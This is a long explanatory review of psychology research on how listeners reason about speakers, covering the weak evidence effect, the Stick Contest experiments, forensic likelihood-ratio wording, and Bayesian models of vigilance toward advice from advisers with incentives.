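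Readers who said the comparison had influenced them were less swayed by it, although they did just as well on this test. Holmes and colleagues think many of them noticed the implication and rejected it because it matched a stereotype. When the report compared children from Wyoming and Montana, who are not stereotyped in this way, these readers were swayed about as much as everyone else. This evidence is indirect because it relies on what people said afterwards about their reasons.

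In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) see framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. This is convincing for the beef, where the label may reflect how lean beef usually is, but less convincing for the maths report. A reader can reasonably infer that the report's writer thinks of boys as the standard, but that is a reason to believe boys are better at maths only if the writer knows something beyond the test results. A reader who notices the implication but ignores it may therefore be reasoning best.

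### Do listeners really think about the speaker?

A listener could reach the same conclusions as the RSA model without reasoning about the speaker each time. Stephen Levinson argued in 2000 that listeners take "some" to mean "not all" by default, as a habit of language use. Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector build the inference into the grammar, roughly as if the sentence contained an unspoken "only". On either view, Laura's knowledge should matter less. Goodman and Stuhlmüller accept that one could amend the grammatical theory so that listeners don't draw the inference when the speaker is ignorant. But they say the theory would need further additions to explain why people kept part of the inference from "one".

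Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986, keeps the idea that listeners work out what the speaker intended but drops Grice's maxims. Listeners consider the easiest interpretations first and stop at one that is relevant enough to be worth the effort. They need not compare the speaker's words with everything else the speaker could have said, and they take "some" to mean "not all" only when the difference matters. If you ask whether there is anything to eat and someone says "some of the apples are ripe", you have your answer and are unlikely to wonder whether the rest are ripe.

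Evidence about effort fits the view that listeners work out the "not all" reading of "some" better than the view that they reach it automatically. Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck found in 2004 that people took longer to reject sentences such as "some elephants are mammals", which requires the "not all" reading, than to accept them. Noveck had found in 2001 that children were more willing than adults to accept such sentences. Neither result counts against the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which predicts what listeners conclude but not the steps they take or how long they need. A good fit between the model and people's answers therefore does not show that they carried out its calculations.

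Habits of language cannot explain how listeners solved the game with the red square, because no convention makes "red" mean "square". They must have considered what else the speaker could have sent, and some of them described doing so. But about 40% of those who believed that an adult had sent the message said they had guessed between the two red objects. Michael Franke and Judith Degen had already found in 2016 that the model of a literal listener best described some players of a similar game.

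Probably not all these people are as literal in conversation, where most adults understand "some" without difficulty. They may rely on habit for familiar phrases and reason about the speaker only when something prompts them to. Mayn and colleagues similarly suggest that people can process a message more or less deeply depending on the situation, and that a message from another adult encourages them to look for an intention behind it.

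## Can weak evidence for a claim lower belief in it?

The teacher's remark about James's punctuality lowered his ratings, but punctuality is poor evidence of mathematical ability. More puzzlingly, evidence that directly supports a claim can also make people believe it less. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, whose testimony makes the defendant's guilt slightly more probable. Several experiments have found that people in such situations become less convinced of the claim than people who receive no evidence at all. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

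Evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 should always raise belief in a claim. If such evidence lowers people's belief, either they are making a mistake or the evidence stops favouring the claim once they consider why somebody presented it.

### Weak arguments in disputes and predictions

Brenner and colleagues found that students who read only one side of a legal dispute leaned towards it. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McenKzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments in which people heard one side and then the other. Sometimes the second side's case was weak, though people who judged it on its own thought it supported that side. Hearing this weak case often made people more confident that the first side was right, and this was more likely when the first side's case was stronger.

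Weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it even outside a dispute, when people have no earlier argument to compare it with. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found this effect and reported five experiments in *When good evidence goes bad* (2011). In one question, described in a Brown University announcement (2011), participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then estimated how likely it was that such cars would make up at least a fifth of the American fleet in 2025. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than those who had not read about the credit, even though other people who judged the credit by itself said it made the outcome more likely.

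*Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) quotes another pair of questions. Everyone read that the Afghan government was in a long conflict with Taliban insurgents, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the country was to have a stable government in five years. Some also read that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops to protect population centres, and they rated a stable government less likely than people who had not read about the troops.

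The effect also appeared when participants chose whether to bet. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment with 98 people, run about a month before the 2010 American congressional elections. Some first read that Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race in Colorado, had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper. Everyone then chose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. Anyone who cares only about average winnings should gamble if they put the Republicans' chance above one in three. People who had read about the endorsement were less likely to gamble. In another experiment with the same payoffs, participants could bet on milk going off by a certain date, and those who read that the fridge had lost power for 30 minutes were less willing to bet on it.

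People do not believe that a power cut makes milk keep longer, so the lower estimates must come from what the evidence leads them to think about, or from what they infer about the person who mentioned it.

### Forgotten causes

Fernbach and colleagues favour the idea that people concentrate on the cause they have just been told about and forget the others. People asked only whether the Republicans will win think of reasons they might, such as voters' usual swing against the president's party. If they have just read about Frazier, they think instead about how much one endorsement could help, and conclude that it wouldn't help much.

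*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* explains what a careful reasoner would do instead. Suppose that a cause, when present, brings about an effect with probability W, and that all the other causes together bring it about with probability A. If they work independently, then

P(effect | cause) = 1 − (1 − W)(1 − A)

With W at 40% and A at 75%, the effect should occur 85% of the time. Someone who forgets the other causes will answer 40%, which is below the 75% expected without the cause they were told about. The error is smaller when that cause is strong. With W at 80% and A still at 75%, the right answer is 95%, so forgetting the other causes makes the answer 15 points too low instead of 45.

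The experiments in that paper taught people about invented categories, such as a type of star whose high density tends to give it many planets. Participants knew how strong each cause was and could look at a diagram while they answered, so they did not have to search their memories for other causes. They still tended to neglect those causes, and their answers were close to correct only when the researchers stated whether the other causes were present or absent. Nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade anyone, so people can neglect other causes without thinking about a persuader.

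In earlier work, Fernbach and colleagues found that people make this mistake mainly when reasoning from a cause to its effect. People who reasoned from an effect to its likely cause took account of other causes and were approximately right. Fernbach told Good Morning America that all five experiments called for quick, intuitive judgments. Sloman thinks that people can weigh several pieces of evidence properly if they have enough incentive.

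### Evidence that falls short of a standard

McKenzie, Lee and Chen proposed a different mechanism, in which people compare each new argument with a minimum acceptable strength. An argument below this threshold counts against its own side, even if it is weakly favourable. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the rule as

new belief = old belief + w × (s − m)

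Here s is the strength of the argument, from −1 to 1, and m is the threshold. The weight w is the old belief if s is below m, and 1 minus the old belief if s is above m. This keeps beliefs between 0 and 1.

Suppose a juror has heard the plaintiff's case and thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is in the right. The defence then makes a weak argument, with a strength of 0.1. If the threshold is 0, the weight w is 0.7 and belief in the defendant rises to 37%. If the plaintiff's strong case has raised the threshold to 0.4, the argument is 0.3 below it, w is 0.3, and belief drops to 21%. Because the threshold can depend on earlier arguments, the rule can explain why weak replies backfired more often after strong first cases.

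The rule describes what happens but gives little reason for having a threshold or for setting it at a particular level. A juror who expects a lawyer to make a good case and hears a poor one might be right to believe the lawyer's claim less, but the rule would give the same result for a juror who did so only out of irritation.

### If there were a better argument

One reason for a threshold is that people who want to prove something usually offer their best evidence, so if it is weak, they probably have nothing stronger. The inference resembles the one about James's reference, except that the speaker's evidence is relevant and favourable, and the listener has to notice that it could have been better.

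Fernbach and colleagues state in their abstract that their second experiment ruled out this explanation. Readers of *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post that reproduced the abstract, disagreed with the paper about whether the effect was irrational. One argued that anyone who presents evidence is generally trying to convince you, so weak evidence can be a good reason to lower your estimate. Another accepted this for politics but thought the same inference would mislead people about a scientific study that happened to find weak evidence. Unlike the first speaker in a debate, who chooses what to say, an honest scientist reports whatever the study found.

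Another commenter suggested that a $250 tax credit was itself discouraging news, because it showed that Congress was offering only token support. That would make the question about cars a poor example of positive evidence, although the people who judged the tax credit by itself considered it positive. The suggestion would not explain the result for the question about milk.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo discussed the weak evidence effect alongside faint praise in an article for New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). Like Fernbach and colleagues, she attributed the effect to people neglecting other causes. Even if a listener's reasoning about the speaker can produce the effect, it may not have done so in Fernbach and colleagues' experiments.

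### A speaker who wants you to believe something

Barnett and colleagues worked out when it would be rational for weak evidence to backfire. They gave the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model a second aim besides informing the listener, which is to make the listener believe a particular claim whether or not it is true:

S(w | s) ∝ [L₀(s | w) × L₀(c | w)^β]^α

The symbols are those of the basic model, except that w can also be something the speaker shows. The new term, L₀(c | w), is the literal listener's belief in the claim c after hearing or seeing w. β sets how much the speaker cares about persuading, and if it is 0, the speaker only wants to inform. The first term still discourages lies, because a statement that is false in state s would make the literal listener assign s zero probability.

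Suppose a game has two cards, each equally likely to be a 1, 2, 3 or 4. The claim is that they add up to 6 or more. This is true of six of the 16 possible deals, so your belief in the claim starts at 0.375. A speaker who can see both cards wants you to believe the claim and must show you one of them. The speaker shows you a 3.

At face value, a 3 is good evidence for the claim and should raise your belief to 0.50, because the other card only has to be a 3 or a 4. A literal listener would move to 0.75 after seeing a 4, to 0.25 after a 2, and to 0 after a 1. The first term in the formula doesn't affect which card the speaker shows, because both cards are real and each gives the literal listener the same amount of information about the hand. With α set to 1, the speaker's chance of showing each card is proportional to the literal listener's belief in the claim after seeing it, raised to the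 power β.

If the cards are a 3 and a 2 and β is 1, the speaker compares 0.50 with 0.25 and shows the 3 two-thirds of the time. If the cards are a 3 and a 4, the speaker compares 0.50 with 0.75 and shows the 3 only two-fifths of the time.

| The speaker's cards | Ways to deal them, out of 16 | Is the claim true? | Chance of showing a 3 if β = 0 | If β = 1 | If β = 2 | If the speaker always shows the best card |
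|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | No | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 2 | No | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | Yes | 1/2 | 2/5 | 4/13 | 0 |
| **Your belief in the claim after seeing a 3** | | | **0.50** | **0.35** | **0.31** | **0.20** |

You find your belief by multiplying each chance by the number of ways to deal that hand, then taking the share of the total that comes from hands that make the claim true. When β is 1, the four products are 2, 1.33, 1 and 0.8. The last two belong to hands that make the claim true, so your belief is 1.8 divided by 5.13, or 0.35.

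This is lower than the 0.375 you started with, so the 3 has counted against the claim. If one card is a 3, the claim is true mainly when the other is a 4, and a speaker with a 4 would probably have shown it. The 3 starts to lower your belief once β passes about one half, so the speaker need not be especially eager. A 4 always raises your belief, to at least about 0.60.

The effect also depends on what the speaker could have shown. If the speaker had seen only one card, they would have had no choice about which card to show, and the 3 would raise your belief to 0.50 however much they wanted to persuade you.

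Barnett and colleagues call this rhetorical sampling and discuss it alongside weak, strong and pedagogical sampling. The person who showed a red ball whenever they had drawn one is an extreme case, in which β is so high that the speaker always shows the best evidence for their claim. With a lower β, the listener can allow for a speaker who favours evidence that helps their claim but sometimes shows something else.

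### The Stick Contest

This account is hard to test with real arguments, because people bring their own knowledge to a question about elections or a jury trial, and it is difficult to say how strong an argument is or could have been. Barnett and colleagues therefore designed a game, the Stick Contest, in which everyone knows the range of possible evidence.

Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge but visible to two contestants. One contestant earns money if the judge decides the average length is more than five inches, and the other if the judge decides it is less. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. The participants knew all this, and the instructions said that every length from one to nine inches was equally likely.

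The researchers recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 passed checks of attention and understanding. Participants first saw an example set of sticks, with lengths of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which ones each contestant would be most likely to show. Then, as the judge, they saw a stick from one contestant and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the average was longer than five inches. The weakest evidence was a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", or a four-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "shorter". Other participants saw sticks one, two or three inches further from the midpoint.

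About two-thirds of participants (485 people) expected the contestants to show their most extreme sticks, and the other 238 expected something less extreme. The table gives each group's average belief in the contestant's claim after seeing the weakest evidence, where 50 means undecided.

| What participants expected contestants to show | Share of participants | Average belief in the claim after the weakest evidence |
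|---|---|---|
| The strongest stick | 67% | 34.7 |
| A weaker stick | 33% | 50.1 |

Weak evidence backfired only among people who expected the strongest evidence. The gap of about 15 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This experiment, run in May 2022 with its analysis fixed in advance, confirmed the result of a smaller one from February 2020. The earlier version had 708 participants, and the contestant arguing for "longer" always went first. The 60% who expected the strongest stick had an average belief of 37.5 after seeing a six-inch stick.

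Participants' written explanations fit the model. One participant who expected the strongest evidence wrote that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". Another reasoned that if a four-inch stick was the shortest available, all the others might well be longer. People who expected weaker evidence more often said they had averaged the sticks they saw.

The answers can also be compared with the correct ones. If the lengths are whole inches, the chance that the average is above five inches is 47% before anyone shows a stick (the chance that it is exactly five is 7%). A six-inch stick picked at random raises the chance of an average above five to 54%. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, a six-inch stick means that all five are at most six inches, and the chance falls to 3%. Under the same rule, a seven-inch stick would lower the chance from 47% to 20%, and an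 eight-inch stick would leave it almost unchanged.

By this standard, the people who expected the strongest stick moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Their average was about 35, while someone certain of that expectation should have been near 3. Some of them may have been less certain, and the average may combine people who corrected fully with people who took the stick at face value. Enke's participants also corrected much too little, although in his task the error left them believing too much of what they saw.

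### How much better does the model fit?

Barnett and colleagues also compared how well several models accounted for everyone's first answer. They scored the models with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises models flexible enough to fit almost anything. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Any stick that favours the claim raises belief | 57.7 |
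| Sticks must exceed a minimum strength, with the same threshold for everyone | −13.3 |
| A mixture of people with and without such a threshold | −11.3 |
| Everyone reasons about a biased contestant | −13.3 |
| A mixture of literal and pragmatic listeners | −10.5 |
| The same mixture, but its proportions depend on which stick people expected | −16.4 |

The simplest model does badly because it cannot produce a weak evidence effect. The others score similarly. The best model leads by about 3 points, and each score has a standard error of about 9. These errors partly cancel out when all the models are scored on the same answers, so the lead may be more reliable than it looks, but Barnett and colleagues do not report the uncertainty of the difference.

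A model that assumes a minimum strength for everyone fits the answers exactly as well as the pragmatic account, in which participants reason about a biased contestant. The pragmatic account fits better only when the model includes which stick each participant expected. In that version, the pragmatic listener describes almost all of the people who expected the strongest stick, and the literal listener describes about 90% of those who expected weaker ones. The fitted value of β is 2.26, so participants seem to have thought that contestants were biased but not certain to show their best stick.

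That comparison is not quite fair, because none of the threshold models could use participants' expectations. A model in which people who expect strong evidence set a higher threshold might do just as well, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their idea could work within the threshold framework. Such a model would describe the same reasoning in other terms, because a threshold that depends on what people expect a speaker to show takes the speaker's choice into account.

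The best model also lowers every predicted answer by about 11 points, to allow for habits in how people use the scale. Some of the drop below 50 therefore comes from this adjustment rather than from reasoning about contestants. The adjustment is the same for both groups, so it cannot explain why they differed.

### People who expect the strongest evidence

The gap between the groups is the main evidence for the pragmatic account, but Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations without changing them. People who predict that a contestant will show the longest stick may also be, for instance, more careful or more interested in the game, which would affect both their predictions and their judgements.

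To check for this, the researchers asked participants at the end for a verdict, an estimate of the average, and guesses at the lengths of the three sticks they had not been shown. These answers were consistent with each other for 89% of the people who expected the strongest evidence and 86% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. Leaving out everyone with inconsistent answers barely changed the main result. The less suspicious group also gave sensible reasons for their predictions. One said that a contestant should "show some variation to gain trust".

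These checks make inattention an unlikely explanation but cannot rule out every other difference. A stronger test would randomly assign people to watch contestants who usually show their best stick or contestants who don't, then have them judge a stick that is only weak evidence. Barnett and colleagues mention this design but point out that the training might change more than people's expectations about which stick a contestant will show.

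The participants also all answered as a contestant before answering as the judge. Thinking about which stick you would show makes it much easier to wonder why someone else showed you theirs, so the experiment may have prompted the reasoning it was designed to detect. Brenner's students became less one-sided after a question about the missing arguments, and a single line of text had much the same effect on Enke's participants. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may not reason this way unprompted. They chose the order they thought would be least confusing, and note that the other explanations do not predict a link between the two sets of answers, whichever came first.

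### Is it the speaker or the missing causes?

The Stick Contest shows that people can lower their belief because of how they reason about the speaker, an explanation that Fernbach and colleagues said they had ruled out. It does not show that the second experiment in *When good evidence goes bad* was wrong. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss that experiment, and they say that reasoning about the speaker need not conflict with other explanations of the effect.

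Both results are plausible because the two situations differ. In the game, the contestants have a known reason to mislead, and the judge knows what the best possible evidence would look like. In the question about cars, nobody is arguing that electric cars will catch on. A reader might still wonder why the experimenter mentioned a $250 tax credit, but has little reason to think it was the best evidence the experimenter could find.

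Neglecting unmentioned evidence also has opposite effects in the two tasks. A person who forgets the reasons why Republicans might win estimates their chances too low. A judge who forgets the four hidden sticks considers only the six-inch stick, which is longer than five inches, and should lean towards "longer". Neglect therefore cannot explain why people in the stick game moved the other way, and reasoning about a persuader is a strained explanation for the milk case. The simplest reading is that two different processes can make weak evidence backfire.

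In the announcement by Brown University, Sloman suggests that you could undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument. If people forget other reasons when they hear a weak one, this should work whoever mentions it. But if they infer that there is nothing stronger, it should work only when the argument comes from the position's own supporters, because an audience that knows you picked your opponents' weakest argument has no reason to think it is their best. Researchers could test the two explanations directly by attributing the same argument to a supporter of the position in some cases and to an opponent in others.

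### When an expert calls the evidence weak

The effect matters in court, where forensic scientists often report their findings as likelihood ratios and many organisations recommend translating the numbers into words. Perkins's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes research by the psychologist Kristy Martire, who gave mock jurors the same evidence in one form or the other. Some read that a shoe mark was 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made it than if it hadn't, and they thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before. Others read the recommended translation, that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support, and they thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. More than half of the participants showed this effect.

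Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, divide a person's odds after hearing the evidence by their odds beforehand, which gives the likelihood ratio the person acted on. Someone who starts at even odds and hears evidence with a ratio of 4.5 should end at 82%. Someone who ends at 45% has acted as if the ratio were 0.82, mistakenly treating incriminating evidence as slightly favouring the defendant.

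None of the explanations fits these jurors perfectly. The pragmatic account works best if jurors think the prosecution would have brought better evidence if it had any, but they have the same reason to think so when the expert gives a number. The wording may matter because jurors can tell from "weak", but not from 4.5, where the evidence falls on a scale that runs up to "very strong". This would also fit the idea that people have a minimum acceptable strength, since a juror deciding whether to convict may feel that weak evidence falls far short of what they need. More simply, people may hear "weak support" as a polite way of saying "no support".

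Morrison and colleagues point out that "weak support" for guilt does not mention how probable the evidence would be if the defendant were innocent. An expert could instead say that the observations are "slightly more probable" if the suspect's shoe made the mark than if another shoe did. None of the studies in their review tested this kind of wording, and Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not settle which format jurors understand best. Using numbers also has problems, since Martire's jurors found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating.

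### A weak argument beside a strong one

Persuaders usually have several arguments and must decide whether to include the weaker ones. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes the dilution effect, in which adding weak positive evidence to very strong positive evidence reduces belief. This suggests that people average the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up.

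Obermaier and Koch (2024) tested this in *The paradox of argument strength*, using arguments from politicians and others with something to promote. In one experiment, a local politician argued for renovating a cultural centre. The strong argument was that better heating and insulation would cut energy use and pollution, and the weak ones were a new window, softer lighting in the foyer and the repair of some broken tiles. In another, a regional politician argued for a new railway route, saying either that it would save passengers half an hour or that the ride would be quieter, smoother and less curvy. Participants rated each project from 1 to 5.

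| Arguments | Support for the renovation | Support for the railway |
|---|---|---|
| The strong argument alone | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| The strong argument and three weak ones | 4.22 | 3.47 |
| The three weak arguments alone | 3.49 | 2.70 |

The weak arguments helped the case for the renovation and hurt the case for the railway. Obermaier and Koch think this is because the weak arguments for the renovation were not weak enough. Readers rated them about 0.8 points below the strong argument on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.3 points for the railway. After two later experiments, on a swimming pool and a health check, Obermaier and Koch concluded overall that moderately strong arguments add to a strong one, while weak arguments detract from it.

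These results do not quite show the weak evidence effect, because nobody rated the projects without reading any arguments. The weak arguments made a strong case less convincing, but they may still have been better than no arguments. Reasoning about the speaker could also explain the pattern. A politician who says a project will save half an hour and then adds that the route is less curvy seems to have run out of good points, and a reader who had expected several more strong arguments would be right to lower their estimate. Averaging predicts the same result even if readers do not think about the politician. Barnett and colleagues found that an averaging rule fitted the Stick Contest less well than the adding version of the older model, but their participants judged a single stick, not a strong argument accompanied by weak ones.

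### Evidence that looks too good

Weak evidence can suggest that a speaker has nothing better, and evidence can also be so strong that the speaker seems to have left something out. *Stronger evidence isn't always better* (Perfors, Navarro and Shafto, 2018) gives the example of a video about a new drug that quotes two sources, who predict that it will be 98% and 96% effective. The average of their predictions makes the drug seem excellent, but you might suspect that the reporter quoted only enthusiasts.

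The researchers first studied the people who choose the evidence. They asked 566 people to imagine being journalists who could quote up to three of the people they had interviewed. Some had interviewed scientists for an article about climate change, and others had interviewed voters for an article about a political candidate. Each had five, ten or fifteen interviewees. All but one of the interviewees were 90% to 96% confident that humans were causing climate change, or that they would vote for the candidate. The remaining one was only 4% confident.

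Most people quoted the dissenter, and they did so as often with fifteen interviewees as with five. If they had wanted only to reflect the average opinion, the number of interviewees should have mattered. The average confidence of three quoted people is 63% if they include the dissenter and 93% if they don't. With five interviewees, the true average is 75%, so quoting the dissenter comes closer, but with fifteen it is 87%, and leaving the dissenter out is much more accurate.

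A second group of 571 people then read an article that quoted two or three interviewees. Readers were much more likely to call the journalist biased if no interviewee dissented, and most often called the journalist impartial if one did. Including a dissenter therefore does seem to make a journalist look fair, although Perfors and colleagues did not establish that participants who included one did so for this reason. They may have wanted to convey that some doubt existed, or to show the full range of opinion.

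Perfors and colleagues call their result a "strong evidence effect", but it does not mirror the weak evidence effect, because the strong evidence did not backfire. Readers of the unanimous articles suspected bias but still believed the claim more than readers of articles with a dissenter did, at 82.8% on average compared with 69.0%. Suspicion may have made the unanimous articles less persuasive, but the experiment cannot show by how much. Participants already had opinions about climate change, and a candidate's chance of winning is not the same as the average voter's confidence in voting for her.

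The finding does help explain why some people in the Stick Contest expected contestants to hold back their best stick. Several of them thought an extreme stick would look suspicious, or a more average one would seem more honest. Barnett and colleagues extended their model to include a speaker who is penalized for seeming biased and a listener who has to infer how biased the speaker is. This version fitted the data slightly better than the original on one measure and no better on another. In their experiment, though, contestants had nothing to gain by seeming fair, because the judge already knew what each was being paid to argue.

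## How do a speaker's motives change the weight of what they say?

The judges in the Stick Contest knew what each contestant was paid to argue. Elsewhere, listeners usually have to work out a speaker's motives from what they know about the person and what that person stands to gain.

### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others, a capacity they call epistemic vigilance. A speaker may misinform you through ignorance or on purpose, so you have reason to judge both their competence and their motives.

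Sperber and colleagues think a speaker's motives are a bigger problem for listeners than the speaker's competence. Other people are wrong no more often than you are, and they know things you don't, so relying blindly on their competence might well benefit you. But their interests rarely match yours exactly. You benefit from a message if it is true and relevant, while the speaker benefits if it has the intended effect on you, true or not. If listeners could not allow for this, listening might do them more harm than good. Since people rely so heavily on what others tell them, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average.

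Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted each one on reading it. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

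Sperber and colleagues compare trust to walking down a crowded street. You walk among strangers without fear, but you keep track of where they are going and take more care when somebody moves oddly. This vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and it helps make ordinary trust safe.

People may know a speaker's motives even when they can't tell whether the speaker is lying. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that people generally do no better than chance at telling liars from truth-tellers, and that most supposed signs of lying are nearly useless. But a customer who can learn nothing from a salesman's face may still know that he earns a commission.

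### How a bonus explains advice away

Barnett and colleagues modelled a speaker who wants the listener to believe a claim. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model a speaker who wants the listener to do something, such as sign up for a credit card, and who may care about the listener as well. The speaker values each action a by mixing the two people's gains:

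J(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

R_L(a) is what the listener gains from the action, R_S(a) is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence. It runs from 0 for someone wholly selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. The speaker then chooses what to say by thinking about how a naive listener would respond:

S(u) ∝ exp[β Σ J(a) π(a | u)]

π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener takes action a after hearing u, and the sum runs over all actions. A higher β means the speaker more reliably picks the statement with the best expected result. The vigilant listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker's advice, comparing how likely the speaker would be to give it if the action were good for the listener with how likely if it were not.

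In a simplified version, there are two credit cards, and each is equally likely to be good for you (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Someone who knows which are good recommends the first card. They expect you to follow the advice, and they always recommend the card with the higher J, tossing a coin to break ties. They may also earn a bonus if you take the first card. The probability that the first card is good for you was 50% before the advice, and the table gives the probability after it.

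| Speaker's benevolence (λ) | No bonus | Bonus worth 1 to the speaker | Bonus worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 57% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For a speaker with λ = 0.8, a bonus worth 1 adds 0.2 to the first card's score. That is enough to break a tie but not enough to make them recommend a bad card over a good one, so they recommend the first card unless it is bad and the second is good. They therefore recommend it in three of the four equally likely cases, and it is good in two of those three. With a bonus worth 5, the same speaker recommends the first card whatever its quality, so you learn nothing from the advice.

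Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. Either a good card or a large bonus could have produced the recommendation, so once you learn about the bonus, the recommendation is weaker evidence that the card is good. The effect is smaller if the speaker cares about you, and it disappears if they care only about you.

### Credit cards, houses and medicines

Oktar and colleagues first tried the idea on 77 people, who imagined that somebody had researched credit cards and was urging them to get one called DoubleCash. Participants became warier when the person stood to gain from the recommendation. When the adviser was a stranger, ratings of the card could fall below the neutral midpoint, so participants thought it might be worse than other cards. The model doesn't predict this, because it treats selfish advice as at worst uninformative, and belief in the table never drops below the 50% it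 started at. Participants may have suspected that a company with a good card wouldn't need to pay people to push it.

A larger study followed in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, with 626 people in the first experiment. Each person read about choosing a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a successful referral. The other two stories varied an estate agent's commission and a drug company's payments to a prescriber in the same way. For all 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the recommended option was much better for them than the others. They then rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each incentive was, and the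 researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model.

People discounted the advice more when the incentive was larger, and less when the adviser seemed benevolent. Benevolence also weakened the effect of the incentive. The model's predictions correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with the average ratings across the 16 combinations. Averaging raises these correlations because it cancels out individual differences. For the typical participant, the correlation was 0.74.

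A much cruder rule did slightly better than the Bayesian model. It subtracts how attractive the incentive is from how benevolent the adviser seems, with no reasoning about what the adviser would have said otherwise. The rule scored 659 points better on the Akaike information criterion, a measure similar to the one used for the Stick Contest. But tiny differences in fit add up over some 10,000 ratings, and the rule and the model each explained about 32% of the variation in the answers. The first experiment as a whole therefore gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian model.

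The two accounts disagree about whether a $10 bonus reduces trust in every adviser equally. The subtraction rule predicts that it does, while the Bayesian model predicts a larger drop for a stranger than for a partner, who is unlikely to mislead you for $10. When the researchers looked only at how much ratings changed from one incentive to the next, the Bayesian model fitted better, by 182 points. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes the evidence weaker.

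### When the adviser's gain is also yours

The second experiment, with 555 people, changed the stories so that the adviser and the listener gained together. The adviser and the new cardholder split the referral bonus equally. Houses that had to be sold urgently came with a high commission and a steep discount for the buyer. Drug companies paid doctors according to how successfully they had treated patients. The subtraction rule still implies that a bigger incentive makes advice worse, but the Bayesian model implies the opposite once it includes the link between the two people's gains.

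Ratings rose with the incentive, as the Bayesian model predicted. The table gives the scores for both experiments, where lower is better.

| Account | Separate gains | Shared gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 32,432 | 30,334 |
| Subtraction rule | 31,772 | 30,744 |

With shared gains, the Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average ratings in each story. The subtraction rule's correlations were −0.59 for the credit card, −0.49 for the medicine and −0.21 for the house, so it often predicted the wrong direction.

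This rules out the idea that people simply give less weight to any paid advice. The researchers accept that a rule of adding the incentive would have fitted the second experiment well, and that people might switch between adding and subtracting it depending on the situation. They reply that such switching would work only because it approximates what the Bayesian model recommends. But a person who knew only when to add and when to subtract would not be imagining what else the adviser might have said, and that part of the model connects it to theories of selected evidence.

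It is also unclear that the shared incentive made people trust the *advice* more. If you split a $1,000 bonus, the card comes with $500 for you, which makes it a better choice than other cards even if the person recommending it is a crook. A discounted house is likewise a better deal whoever mentions it. In the medical story, a large payment is evidence that the doctor is good at treating patients, so it bears on competence as well as motives. The model allows for this, because it lets the adviser's gain change the listener's expectations directly. Its formula is

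P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × x

where x is the adviser's gain, from 0 to 1, and ρ is how closely the two people's gains go together. If ρ is 0.6, an adviser who gains the maximum raises your chance of gaining from 50% to 80% before you have considered the advice at all. A control group who learned about the bonus without hearing any recommendation would have shown how much of the increase came from the advice.

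The design also made motives hard to overlook. Participants read an explanation of referral bonuses and then judged the same recommendation at four prices in a row, which strongly suggested that the price mattered. In the second experiment, they also had to say whether the adviser's bonus would benefit them. The researchers gave feedback on the answers and excluded 83 people who did not grasp the link. No participant chose a real card or took a real medicine. The experiments therefore show that people can combine what they know about motives sensibly when someone sets it out for them. Enke's participants also understood how their evidence was filtered, but many neglected the filtering once they were busy with the numbers.

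### Advice from a rival

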